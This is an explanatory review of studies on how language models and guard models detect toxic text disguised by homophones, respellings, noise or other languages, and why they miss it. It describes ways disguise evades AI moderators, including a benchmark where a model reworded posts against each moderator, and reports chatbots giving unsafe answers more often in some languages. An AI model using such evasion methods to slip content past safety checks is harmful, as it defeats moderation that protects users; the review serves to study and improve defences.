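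The hardest disguises in Korean differed from those in Chinese. After training on disguised text, HateBERT misclassified 27 percent of the Korean sentences with a phonological change, the lowest share of the five classes, compared with 35 percent of those with altered spacing or syllable order and 36 percent of those with added symbols. In Chinese, on CNTP, homophones caused the largest loss and shuffled characters one of the smallest. The writing systems may explain part of this difference, since a Chinese homophone is a different character with its own meaning, while a Korean sound change often leaves most of the word's letters in place. But the comparison is rough because HateBERT had already trained on these disguises and each sentence contained several at once.

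### Disguised English

Older English detectors were easy to mislead. *Combating Toxic Language*, a 2025 review, cites two examples. In a 2019 experiment by Kurita and colleagues, altered characters cut the recall of a detector based on BERT, an early language model, by more than half in some cases. On TaeBench, a 2024 benchmark, open-source detectors and commercial services missed more than 77 percent of the altered texts.

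There is less evidence on current models. Four recent models did well on HateCheck, an English test set that contains some respelled insults, but Lee and colleagues list it among the datasets that don't pair disguised texts with their originals.

In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) wrote 20 short false statements in English about COVID-19 and disguised each one in seven ways and at five strengths. They then asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Llama, Qwen and Grok, whether the results contained misinformation. Detection fell significantly as the disguise grew heavier in 45 of the 49 combinations of model and type of disguise. Because the study tested misinformation, its results bear on toxicity only indirectly.

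The drop in detection depended on how the statements were altered. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80 percent of them when about half of each one was misspelled, but only 20 percent when code words replaced the four most important words.

The result for code words probably overstates the loss. When Fillies and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to restore the original wording, it succeeded in only 40 percent of cases after a single substitution. They didn't test whether people could do better, so some of the disguised statements may no longer have conveyed anything false. They had also kept only statements that GPT-4o classified correctly in plain wording, so that model's baseline was perfect by design. They included no true statements to measure false positives.

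### English instructions for Chinese text

A Chinese insult can become harder to detect when only the language of the instruction changes. Yang and colleagues gave their nine models the main CNTP instruction in Chinese and in an English translation. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the Chinese instruction and the second is for the English one.

| Model | Original texts (%) | Disguised texts (%) | Loss (points) |
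|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 → 77.3 | 72.6 → 44.3 | 8.7 → 33.0 |
| Qwen-turbo | 90.6 → 89.9 | 85.6 → 69.4 | 5.0 → 20.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.5 → 86.0 | 67.0 → 54.6 | 18.6 → 31.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 72.5 → 62.9 | 60.0 → 41.2 | 12.5 → 21.7 |
| o3-mini | 91.8 → 90.3 | 70.1 → 65.3 | 21.7 → 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1 → 70.9 | 59.5 → 44.4 | 23.5 → 26.5 |
| GLM-4-Air | 89.5 → 91.9 | 73.7 → 73.3 | 15.8 → 18.7 |
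| Yi-1.5-9B | 90.6 → 84.4 | 78.9 → 72.3 | 11.7 → 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9 → 73.8 | 70.3 → 59.9 | 20.7 → 13.8 |
| Average | 86.2 → 80.8 | 70.8 → 58.3 | 15.4 → 22.5 |

The English instruction increased the loss for eight of the nine models, and GPT-4o went from the second-smallest loss to the largest. The loss shrank only for Qwen2.5-7B, because its detection rate fell more on the original sentences (17 points) than on the disguised ones (10 points). GLM-4-Air's loss grew by 3 points, almost entirely because it caught more of the original insults.

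A stricter threshold can't explain all of this, because it would also have lowered detection of the original insults. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-turbo caught nearly as many of those as before, or slightly more, while their detection rates on disguised text fell by 12 and 16 points. A stricter threshold also can't explain all of GPT-4o's results after an adjustment for its lower starting point. If the false positive rate under each instruction was the same for original and disguised text, disguise lowered GPT-4o's d' by about 0.3 with the Chinese instruction and 0.9 with the English one.

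Some of GPT-4o's change comes from the two disguises that had raised its detection rate. With the English instruction, traditional characters lowered the rate by 2.8 points instead of raising it by 12.4, and full pinyin lowered it by 15.6 points instead of raising it by 7.3. GPT-4o's average loss over the other six disguises also grew, from 14.9 to 41.0 points, and its detection rate on homophones fell from 49 to 21 percent.

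Yang and colleagues conclude that models detect more toxic text when the instruction is in the same language as the text. Their data fit this, since all nine models had a higher average detection rate on disguised text with the Chinese instruction, although GLM-4-Air's advantage was only half a point. But translating the instruction also changes its wording, which can matter more than its language. Qwen-turbo's rate on disguised text fell by 16 points when the Chinese instruction was translated into English, but by 40 points when it was replaced with a shorter Chinese one.

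Xiao and colleagues used a simpler instruction in ToxiCloakCN, a single question with almost the same content in English and Chinese. GPT-4o's macro F1 fell by 0.143 on text with emoji when the question was in English, compared with 0.042 when it was in Chinese. On homophones, it fell slightly less with the English question (0.055) than with the Chinese one (0.069). The three open-weight models lost more with the English question on both emoji and homophones, but the difference between languages was never more than 0.017.

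With English instructions, homophones lowered GPT-4o's detection rate by 56 percentage points on CNTP but its macro F1 by only 0.055 on ToxiCloakCN. GPT-4o may have applied CNTP's rule that unclear sentences count as non-toxic more often when the instructions were in English, but neither study tested this.

Matching the script of the question to the script of the text seems to matter less. Xiao and colleagues also converted whole sentences to pinyin, which uses Latin letters. The three open-weight models then did slightly better with the English question, but GPT-4o still did better with the Chinese one, scoring 0.741 against 0.678 on sentences without homophones.

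An operator who moderates Chinese posts with an English instruction could easily translate the instruction into Chinese. On CNTP, that would have raised the average detection rate on disguised insults by about 12 points. Yang and colleagues don't report false positive rates for the English instruction, so part of this gain might come from the moderator flagging more posts overall, including harmless ones.

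### Plain text in other languages

Moderation systems can miss more unsafe requests in one language than in another, even when the requests are not disguised. In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Fu and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate unsafe English requests into nine languages common in Southeast Asia, including Thai, Vietnamese, Khmer, Lao and Burmese. They then tested two sizes of Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation service on the translations.

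| Moderator | Detection rate, English | Detection rate, nine other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 58.8% | 49.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.7% | 29.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 45% | 45% |

In English, OpenAI's service and the larger Llama Guard did about equally well. In the other languages, the service caught half as many unsafe requests as it did in English, while Llama Guard lost only 9 points.

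The smaller Llama Guard showed no loss, but it had little ability to detect unsafe texts in the first place. Only 36 percent of the texts it flagged were unsafe, the same share as in the whole test, so flagging texts at random would have given the same precision. The model's d' over all ten languages was therefore about zero.

Machine translation may explain some of the other two moderators' losses, because Shan and colleagues did not have people check that the translated requests were still harmful. Most of the requests concern crime and other dangers. Only about a tenth are hateful or discriminatory, and the larger Llama Guard detected less than 30 percent of those.

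Shan and colleagues report a bigger drop, 18 points, for the larger Llama Guard on requests that use tricks to get past a chatbot's safeguards. That figure compares plainly worded English requests with tricky ones in all ten languages, so it doesn't separate the effect of language from the effect of the tricks.

Newer guard models have narrower gaps between languages. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives F1 scores for several of them on PolyGuard, a test with the same material in many languages. The scores below are for chatbot replies.

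| Guard model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (strict) | 78.4 | 76.6 | 77.2 | 76.9 | 77.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 77.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| WildGuard-7B | 74.5 | 70.8 | 44.4 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 69.7 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66.4 | 56.0 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 51.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 51.3 | 46.9 | 43.6 | 45.2 | 44.5 |

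Qwen3Guard did almost equally well in all five languages, but WildGuard lost 30 points in Arabic. Llama Guard 4 lost about 20 points between English and Arabic, while the earlier Llama Guard 3 lost 7, so a later version doesn't always have a smaller gap.

Users' prompts are closer than replies to the posts that a social network moderates, and the results for them are similar. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 89.8 in English and 85.9 in Arabic for Qwen3Guard-8B, and 56.6 and 40.5 for ShieldGemma. Small differences between these scores mean little, because ShieldGemma's average on replies was 46.8 in the first study and 41.0 in the second, on what should be the same test.

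RTP-LX, an older collection of toxic prompts in 28 languages, is more directly about toxicity. *SingGuard* (2026) reports a recall on this collection of 29.4 percent for Llama Guard 3 and 27.0 percent for ShieldGemma. The paper says several guard models reach high precision because they flag too little text in languages other than English.

The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 75 percent of the prompts were toxic, and that Llama Guard 3 flagged about 4.3 percent of the harmless prompts and ShieldGemma about 1.6 percent. Their d' values, which measure how well each model separated toxic from harmless prompts, were therefore about 1.2 and 1.5. Both models used strict thresholds, and ShieldGemma had the higher d' even though it caught slightly fewer toxic prompts.

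Such a high share of toxic prompts also makes F1 misleading. *PGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.877 on RTP-LX for Qwen3Guard-8B, nearly twice Llama Guard 3's 0.450 in the earlier study. If its test had the same mix of prompts, a rule that flagged everything would have scored 0.86. Qwen3Guard's higher score could mean that it recognizes toxicity in many languages far better than Llama Guard does, or mainly that it flags many more prompts, toxic or not.

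### Why chatbots refuse less in some languages

A difference between languages can come from the model, the language or particular texts. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) separate these causes statistically in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, a Stanford study from May. They measured how often chatbots refused harmful requests, not how well moderators detected toxic text. Their method could carry over to moderation, but the size of the effects may not, because a chatbot can recognize a request as harmful and still answer it.

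The researchers used 315 requests in each of ten languages, including English, Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. They tested models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families in 61 configurations, each combining a model with a setting for how random its answers are. Each configuration answered each request ten times in each language, giving about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged whether the responses were safe.

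The analysis adapts item response theory, which testing agencies use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Here the models are the students and the harmful requests are the questions:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) - (β + γ + τ)])

The chance of a safe response depends on the model's ability minus the request's difficulty, multiplied by how sharply the request distinguishes safer models from less safe ones. The function σ converts this product into a probability, where 0 becomes 50 percent and larger numbers approach 100 percent.

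| Symbol | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Ability to respond safely | Model |
| δ | Change in that ability outside English | Model and language |
| β | Difficulty of the request in English | Request |
| γ | Extra difficulty of the language as a whole | Language |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this request in this language | Request and language |
| α | How sharply the request distinguishes models | Request |

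Suppose a model has an ability of 1, a request has a difficulty of 0 in English, and α is 1. The model then responds safely σ(1) = 73 percent of the time. If Swahili adds 0.3 to the difficulty of every request, the share falls to σ(0.7) = 67 percent. If Swahili adds a further 0.5 to the difficulty of this request (τ = 0.5), the share falls to σ(0.2) = 55 percent. Comparing the two languages directly would show only the total drop from 73 to 55 percent.

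The data alone can't fully separate γ from τ, because raising every request's τ in Swahili has the same effect as raising γ. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests that behaved most similarly across all the languages and held their τ close to zero. They also set γ, δ and τ to zero in English, which makes English the reference point for the other languages.

Of the 61 chatbot configurations, 22 gave unsafe responses most often in English, even though English is the language with the most training data. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0 percent of responses in English and 12.3 percent of those in Bengali were unsafe. The lower Bengali rate wasn't simply due to the models failing to understand the requests, since a check of Grok's safe responses found that only about 2 percent showed a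 lack of comprehension.

The 22 configurations represent far fewer than 22 models, because the researchers ran the same model at several settings. Which configurations show the reversal also depends on the prompts. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but eight GPT configurations were new to the group and eight Grok configurations were no longer in it.

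Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, but bad translations still mattered for individual requests. Native speakers checked 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and rated 40 of them poor or unintelligible. Those 40 had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good translations. In one of the worst, a request about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up. This result doesn't rule out problems with the machine translations in SEALGuard, because Zhang and colleagues used a dataset that its makers describe as translated by native speakers.

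Some requests were unusually hard in another language even when perfectly translated. Native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a slur specific to the United States or wording that sounded less threatening in the other language. Insults seem especially prone to this problem because their force depends so much on local usage.

A moderation study that borrowed this method would need to add harmless texts. Zhang and colleagues treat all 315 requests as harmful, although GPT-5.2 rated 45 of them as benign or mostly harmless. Native speakers also pointed out a seemingly benign request, which asks how to stop criminals from misusing the writer's credit card, and refusing it counts as a safe response. The ability θ therefore reflects both how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily it refuses. Grok's better record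 in Bengali could come from either.

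## Can language models read the disguised words?

Language models can often give the pronunciation of a disguised word but fail to identify the word it stands for. This failure probably explains much of the large drop in toxicity detection on Chinese homophones. It can't explain why models also miss hostile text in normal spelling, such as the indirect replies in Kang and colleagues' study, because that text has no disguised words.

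### Tokens contain no sound

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list. Each token has a number, and the model receives only these numbers. This step ignores how words sound, as Liao and Shi (2026) point out in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*.

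*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a harmless joke on the Chinese internet, where people write "cup" when they mean "tragedy" because both words sound like "beiju". Suppose a tokenizer lists "tragedy" as number 5,210 and "cup" as number 18,764. Someone who reads "Tragedies always make people feel heavy-hearted" aloud in Chinese hears the same thing with either word. The model receives 18,764 instead of 5,210, and nothing about the numbers indicates that the words sound alike. It has learned from its training texts that 5,210 tends to appear near words about grief and 18,764 near words about tea.

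Models trained only on text can still learn pronunciations, because dictionaries and language lessons describe them in writing. English spelling gives further clues, which smaller tokens make easier to use. Liao and Shi trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal states whether two English words rhyme. When the models processed words letter by letter, the classifiers' best accuracy rose from 66 to 79 percent for GPT-2 and from 80 to 85 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would give 50 percent. Chinese characters give fewer clues, because many contain a component that hints at the sound but none show the full pronunciation.

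### Recovering words from homophones

Yue and colleagues built Phun-Bench to test whether models can use the pronunciations they have learned. They first checked that the models had learned them by asking for the pinyin of 5,345 Chinese characters with only one pronunciation. On moderately common characters, DeepSeek-V3 scored 99.8 percent, GPT-4o 99 percent and Qwen3-8B 91 percent, while three native speakers averaged 72 percent. On the rarest characters, DeepSeek-R1 scored 83 percent and the native speakers 46 percent.

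The two main tasks were harder for the models but easier for the native speakers. In one, the model saw four characters that make no sense together but sound exactly like a common idiom, and had to name the idiom. In the other, it had to find the pun word in a sentence and give the word it stands for. The native speakers got nearly everything right on both tasks, though they answered only about 100 questions on each.

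The table gives the models' results in percent. The second and third columns cover the two steps of the idiom task, which the researchers tested separately.

| Model | Idiom task: characters to pinyin | Idiom task: pinyin to idiom | Idiom task: characters to idiom | Pun word spotted | Pun word restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 66.4 | 98.0 | 78.2 |
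| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 94.6 | 61.8 | 97.6 | 71.2 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 93.0 | 96.2 | 80.7 | 98.0 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.5 | 95.4 | 35.1 | 96.5 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 97.2 | 89.7 | 56.3 | 94.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 95.6 | 82.6 | 15.2 | 95.7 | 34.5 |
| GLM4-9B | 89.8 | 71.2 | 12.4 | 94.7 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.9 | 41.9 | 0.7 | 90.0 | 15.2 |

Every model spotted far more pun words than it restored, which Yue and colleagues attribute to meaning. A model can detect from meaning that a word doesn't fit its sentence, but it needs the word's sound to find the word it replaced. Detecting an odd word may not be enough for moderation. CNTP's instruction, for example, was to treat sentences of unclear meaning as non-toxic.

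### From character to sound to word

GPT-4o wrote the correct pinyin for 99.6 percent of the disguised idioms, and it named 94.6 percent of the idioms when it started from the pinyin. If it had simply done one step after the other, it should have recovered about 94 percent:

0.996 × 0.946 = 0.94

When it received only the characters, it recovered 61.8 percent. Qwen3-8B without reasoning reached 15.2 percent, although the two steps together imply 79 percent.

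Yue and colleagues conclude that models have only weak direct links between words that sound alike, and do better when they go from character to sound and then from sound to word. They suggest this is because a word appears next to its pinyin in training texts far more often than next to an arbitrary homophone. In the written reasoning they examined, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B likewise first write out the pinyin, then search for an idiom that matches it.

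When the researchers gave the models a single character and asked for others with the same pronunciation, however, several did as well or better without the intermediate step. Dictionaries list characters by sound, so the models may have memorized these groups.

The two-step route could explain why, on CNTP, models caught many more insults written in full pinyin than in homophones, since pinyin supplies the first step. But adding pinyin raised GPT-4o's recall on the RedNote comments by only about 6 points, and Ma and colleagues also found it of limited use for recovering the original words from internet homophones. One reason may be that many real homophones are inexact, unlike those in Phun-Bench, which all match exactly. In another example from Ma and colleagues, people write "pear" for "pressure" although the tones differ, so the exact pinyin leads to "pear".

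The sentence around a homophone can also make it harder to decode. DeepSeek-R1 named 97.7 percent of the words behind the puns from the pinyin alone, but restored only 81.3 percent when it had to work from the sentence. Mistakes in spotting the pun word or writing its pinyin explain less than a third of this drop, because the three steps together should have given 93 percent. The literal sense of the sentence may have led the model to a wrong answer, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o and the comment about the sheltered building.

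### Reasoning and memory

Qwen3-8B recovered 56.3 percent of the idioms with reasoning switched on and 15.2 percent with it off. Its gain on puns was much smaller, from 34.5 to 42.2 percent, and may not be real, because the score rose only from 35 to 36 percent when Yue and colleagues ran the model again in a comparison of eight Qwen3 models. The largest Qwen3 model improved on both tasks, from 37 to 98 percent on idioms and from 54 to 70 percent on puns.

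In the idiom task, the model is told that the four characters hide an idiom and that only their sound matters. A moderator usually has to consider this possibility without being told, and then work out which characters to examine. The large gain on idioms is therefore a poor guide to performance in moderation. The smaller gain on puns is closer to what reasoning models achieved on the RedNote comments, although the model is also told in the pun task that there is something to find.

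Models restore some disguised words from memory. Ma and colleagues collected 365 well-known homophones from the Chinese platforms Weibo and Tieba, then made four new variants of each by changing characters. The table shows how often models restored the original word.

| Model | Known homophones | New variants (average) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3% | 51.4% |
| o3-mini | 62.2% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% | 6.5% |
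| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2% | 2.2% |

Some variants were harder because they also changed the tones. But DeepSeek-R1 dropped to 63.6 percent even on the variants closest to the known homophones, and the published examples of these keep the pronunciation exactly.

*Reasoning or Memorization* (2026), a separate study with almost the same title, found a similar pattern in traditional Chinese riddles, many of which depend on wordplay. Leading Chinese models were on average 23.6 points less accurate on newly invented riddles than on existing ones. For models trained mainly on English, the difference was less than 10 points. A test built from popular disguises may therefore overstate how well a model reads new ones, especially if the model was trained on a lot of Chinese internet text.

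### Telling two characters apart by sound

A Mandarin syllable has up to three parts: an opening consonant (the initial), the remaining sounds (the final), and a tone. Ji, Hu and Hu (2026) tested models on each part separately in *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*. In their main task, the model had to choose between two statements that a pair of characters sounds identical, one true and one false. In the false statement, the characters differed in one or more of the three parts.

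The table shows how often models chose the true statement. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| What differs in the false pair | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, final and tone | 56.3% | 76.8% | 78.7% | 88.2% | 98.4% |
| Initial only | 53.6% | 67.7% | 67.1% | 81.7% | 92.3% |
| Final only | 53.9% | 66.7% | 69.1% | 80.0% | 90.7% |
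| Tone only | 51.6% | 54.7% | 55.7% | 59.0% | 72.7% |

The first three columns show base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. All six Qwen2.5 base models had between 51.1 and 55.7 percent accuracy on pairs that differed only in tone, barely better than guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model tested with reasoning off, did far better but still chose wrongly on more than a quarter of these pairs.

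Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose training included audio, beat the text-only Qwen2.5-7B in every row, but by only about 4 points on tone. Part of its lead may come from the test format. Omni and DeepSeek answered multiple-choice questions, while the researchers tested the base models by checking which statement the model assigned a higher probability. That method also favors statements containing common characters.

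The weakness on tone probably matters less for disguised insults than its size suggests, because internet homophones often ignore tone. Initials and finals narrow down the possible words much more than tone does, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash distinguished both more than 90 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to recognize many homophones among common characters when the model is asked to compare two of them.

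Ji and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify a character's initial, final or tone from the internal states of the Qwen2.5 models. The classifiers could already identify tone fairly well from the model's first representation of a character. They identified initials and finals much better in later layers, after the model had processed the character further.

The researchers then altered the model's internal states to make it favour characters with a different initial, final or tone. They measured the effect as the probability of characters with the new feature minus the probability of those with the old one. This difference peaked at an average of 0.52 for initials, 0.40 for finals and 0.16 for tone. So the model contains information about tone but makes little use of it. Training with audio made all three features easier to identify but did not make the output easier to change.

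In Qwen2.5-7B, the classifiers identified initials and finals better when the words before the character mentioned its pronunciation than when they mentioned its meaning. Moderation instructions are nearly always about meaning, so they may leave a model's knowledge of sounds mostly unused. Ji and colleagues did not test moderation instructions, however. Even with Guo and colleagues' warning about homophones, ordinary models still missed about half of the offensive RedNote comments.

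### Text with added noise

Homophones change the tokens and also remove the original word. Disguises that keep every original character can help show how much the unusual tokens matter by themselves. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested such disguises in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. They scattered meaningless characters through exam questions to make it harder for students to cheat with a chatbot, and separately tested text they had split into single-character tokens without adding any characters.

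The next table shows accuracy on school-level mathematics problems for three models that answered without a reasoning mode.

| Model | Normal text | Single-character tokens | Light noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chat model | 96.3% | not tested | 82.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 91.4% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 10.0% | 1.1% |

Splitting the text did little harm to these models, although it hurt very small ones such as Qwen3-0.6B, which fell from 58.9 to 24.0 percent. Noise did much more damage, and how much varied by model family. DeepSeek's reasoning model was the most robust, with 70.6 percent under heavy noise.

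The models don't seem to remove the noise by a fixed rule. When Qwen3-30B wrote out the clean question, it produced whole words instead of copying one letter at a time. Its accuracy under light noise fell from 43.4 to 5.2 percent when a long, irrelevant introduction came before the question, even though the pattern of noise stayed the same. The Qwen3 models' internal states for clean and noisy text remained fairly similar through most layers, and some attention heads (the components that select which tokens to use) focused mainly on the real characters. Zhuo and colleagues hypothesize that the models gradually filter out the noise as they process the text.

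Asking Qwen3-30B for the clean text first raised its accuracy under light noise from 43.4 to 66.0 percent, and to 78.8 percent with a worked example. With this prompting, the model could read many questions that it had otherwise failed to read.

These results are evidence against a simple version of the token explanation, in which any unfamiliar token sequence makes a text unreadable. Large models can cope with unfamiliar tokens when the text still contains the original characters. A homophone replaces the original word, and the only link between the two is their sound, which the model's input doesn't contain. This is consistent with the results on CNTP, where homophones caused about twice the loss that splitting characters into their components did. But the comparison is indirect, because Zhuo and colleagues tested only mathematics and programming.

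### Do better readers detect more?

If models missed insults mainly because they couldn't read them, models that recover more disguised words should also detect more disguised toxicity. The few models tested on both show mixed results. DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better than GPT-4o on both Phun-Bench tasks. On CNTP, however, it caught 39 percent of the insults disguised with homophones, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o, although DeepSeek-V3 had been slightly ahead on normal spelling. The studies may have used different versions of the two models.

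On the RedNote comments, reading ability matches separability (d') better than recall. Of the three models also tested on puns, GPT-4o restored the most puns and had the highest d', followed by QwQ-32B and then Qwen2.5-72B on both measures. But GPT-4o had the lowest recall of the three. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show how a strict threshold could lower a model's recall even when it reads the disguised words better than other models.

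Tests on toxic text itself also suggest that models have trouble reading disguised words. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Baichuan2 did poorly at finding and correcting disguised characters in toxic Chinese sentences. Under its stricter score, a sentence counts as wrong if the model misses one disguised character or changes an ordinary one, so a model can fail even when it has interpreted the insult correctly.

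Models also left in more toxicity when asked to rewrite disguised insults politely, according to *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025). They may not have recognized the insults, or they may have recognized them but softened them too little.

Fillies and colleagues come closest to testing both abilities together, because their seven models classified the disguised COVID-19 statements and also tried to restore the altered words. GPT-4o-mini usually failed to restore even a single code word, but it still flagged most of the statements until they contained about three code words, apparently because the rest of the sentence revealed the false claim. At the heaviest level of phonetic respelling, by contrast, it restored most of the words but flagged only about half of the statements.

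The researchers conclude that detection and restoration rely on partly different signals, but one of their arguments for this doesn't work. They write that models detected text with emoji reliably but had more trouble restoring it, and they cite statistically significant results for six models in detection and four in restoration. Those are the numbers of models whose performance fell steadily as the disguise grew heavier, and they don't measure how well the models performed.

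The results for GPT-4o-mini are better evidence, but they are averages over 20 statements, so they don't show whether the model correctly restored the statements it failed to flag.

### How to separate reading from judging

A better experiment would ask one model, in separate conversations, to judge an insult, judge a disguised version of it, and restore the disguised version to its original wording. Comparing the answers would narrow down the cause of each miss.

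| Flags the original? | Restores the disguised text? | Flags the disguised text? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The model can't read the disguise |
| Yes | Yes | No | It can read the disguise but didn't do so when judging, or read it without objecting |
| No | Yes | No | It doesn't consider the insult toxic in any spelling |
| Yes | No | Yes | It flags the text without recovering the word, perhaps for the wrong reason |

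The second row still has two possible explanations. The model may not have read the disguised insult when it judged the text, or it may have read the insult and not flagged it. To separate these, the researchers could ask the model to write out the restored text and then judge it in the same answer. Suppose a model flags 86 of 100 insults in normal spelling and 51 in disguise, and can restore 25 of the 35 it no longer flags. Being unable to read the disguise then explains at most about 10 of the lost detections. If the model flags 20 of the 25 after writing them out, it probably had not read those 20 when it first judged them. It read the remaining 5 but still did not flag them.

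Asking a model to restore a text also signals that something is hidden in it, which might make the model more likely to flag it as toxic even if it is harmless. The experiment therefore also needs disguised harmless texts. If the model flags more of those after restoring them, part of the gain in detection comes from a lower threshold for flagging text.

A test of whether models can read disguised words should give credit for the right meaning as well as the exact word. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 newly coined Chinese expressions in *CNeo-Bench*. For several types of expression, models described the meaning correctly but gave a paraphrase when asked for the original form. A test that accepted only the original form would count these answers as failures to read.

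The Korean dataset KOTOX already contains much of the material for such an experiment. Lee and colleagues asked models to classify its disguised sentences, both toxic and neutral, but to restore only the neutral ones. For the toxic ones, the models had to recover the text and remove its toxicity in a single step, so a poor result could reflect a failure at either task. Asking them to restore the toxic sentences without removing the toxicity would measure recovery separately.

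## Why do some model families lose more than others?

No model family is consistently better than the others at detecting disguised toxicity. Four Chinese tests rank the families in different orders, and the order of two models reverses between the two newest tests. Much of the difference between families seems to come from how readily models flag text, what they count as toxic and how researchers score their answers. The evidence for other explanations, such as more Chinese training data, is weaker.

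### Four rankings that disagree

The table ranks the models in each test by their miss rate on disguised text, with 1 being the lowest rate. It uses miss rates because PCR-ToxiCN lacks the original wording needed to calculate a loss. QwQ-32B counts as a Qwen model and R1-Llama-8B as a DeepSeek model.

| Family | CNTP (9 models) | PCR-ToxiCN (7 models) | CITA (5 language models) | EvoHarmBench, abusive posts (7 frontier models) |
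|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 8, 9 | – | 1 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 4, 6, 7 | 3, 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude | – | – | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini | – | – | 5 | 2 |
| GLM | 3 | – | – | 7 |
| Yi | 2 | – | – | – |
| Llama | – | 5 | – | – |
| Kimi | – | – | – | 6 |

DeepSeek's models rank last on CNTP but first in CITA. GLM ranks third of nine on CNTP but last in EvoHarmBench, and OpenAI ranks fourth of five in CITA but first in EvoHarmBench.

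Different model versions explain some of these changes, but not all. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 78.7 percent of the disguised replies in CITA and 48.3 percent of the reworded abusive posts in EvoHarmBench. Qwen3-8B, one of the small models that Jian and colleagues tested alongside the seven in the table, did worse on EvoHarmBench, missing 46.7 percent in CITA and 93.2 percent in EvoHarmBench.

The two older tests also share three models. On CNTP's homophones, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest detection rate (53.5 percent), followed by GPT-4o (49.0) and o3-mini (48.6). The order was reversed on the RedNote comments in PCR-ToxiCN, which also rely on sound.

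The texts and instructions differed too. CITA consists of indirect replies that a Qwen model wrote for the test, while EvoHarmBench starts from real posts and also covers pornography, spam, gambling and advertising. EvoHarmBench instructed moderators to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient, whereas PCR-ToxiCN warned the ordinary models about homophones in its instructions. In EvoHarmBench, a DeepSeek model also tuned its rewording against each moderator separately, so no two moderators judged the same final texts. Small models such as Qwen3-8B may be easier to defeat with this kind of tuning.

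The overall ranking in EvoHarmBench predates the DeepSeek rewording, which widened the gaps. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini missed an average of 35 percent of the original posts across all categories, and the four Chinese models missed 41 percent. After rewording, the averages rose to 73 and 86 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't seem to have had particular trouble with text from its own family, since its miss rate rose by 45 percentage points, about as much as Kimi's and GLM's.

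Jian and colleagues' sample may have put the Chinese models at a disadvantage, because every post in it had already passed a Chinese platform's moderation. If those platforms used Qwen or similar models, the sample would contain an unusually large share of posts that such models miss.

### More Chinese training data

Kang and colleagues find DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B, which they describe as Chinese-centered, more robust than GPT, Claude and Gemini, which they call more English-centric. But the first two models already missed fewer toxic posts in ordinary text. On the study's five public collections, DeepSeek-R1 missed an average of 27 percent of toxic posts and Qwen3-8B 32 percent, while the other three missed between 48 and 58 percent.

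Their lead therefore doesn't show that indirect wording and disguise affected them less. Qwen3-8B's miss rate was 14.1 points higher on the indirect, disguised replies than on the openly hostile ones, the largest increase of the five language models. DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest increase, at 7.4 points, but Gemini's was nearly as small, at 7.8.

EvoHarmBench contradicts the explanation more directly, because all four Chinese models missed more than the three American ones. CNTP also showed no clear advantage for Chinese models. A developer's country only roughly indicates how much Chinese text a model was trained on.

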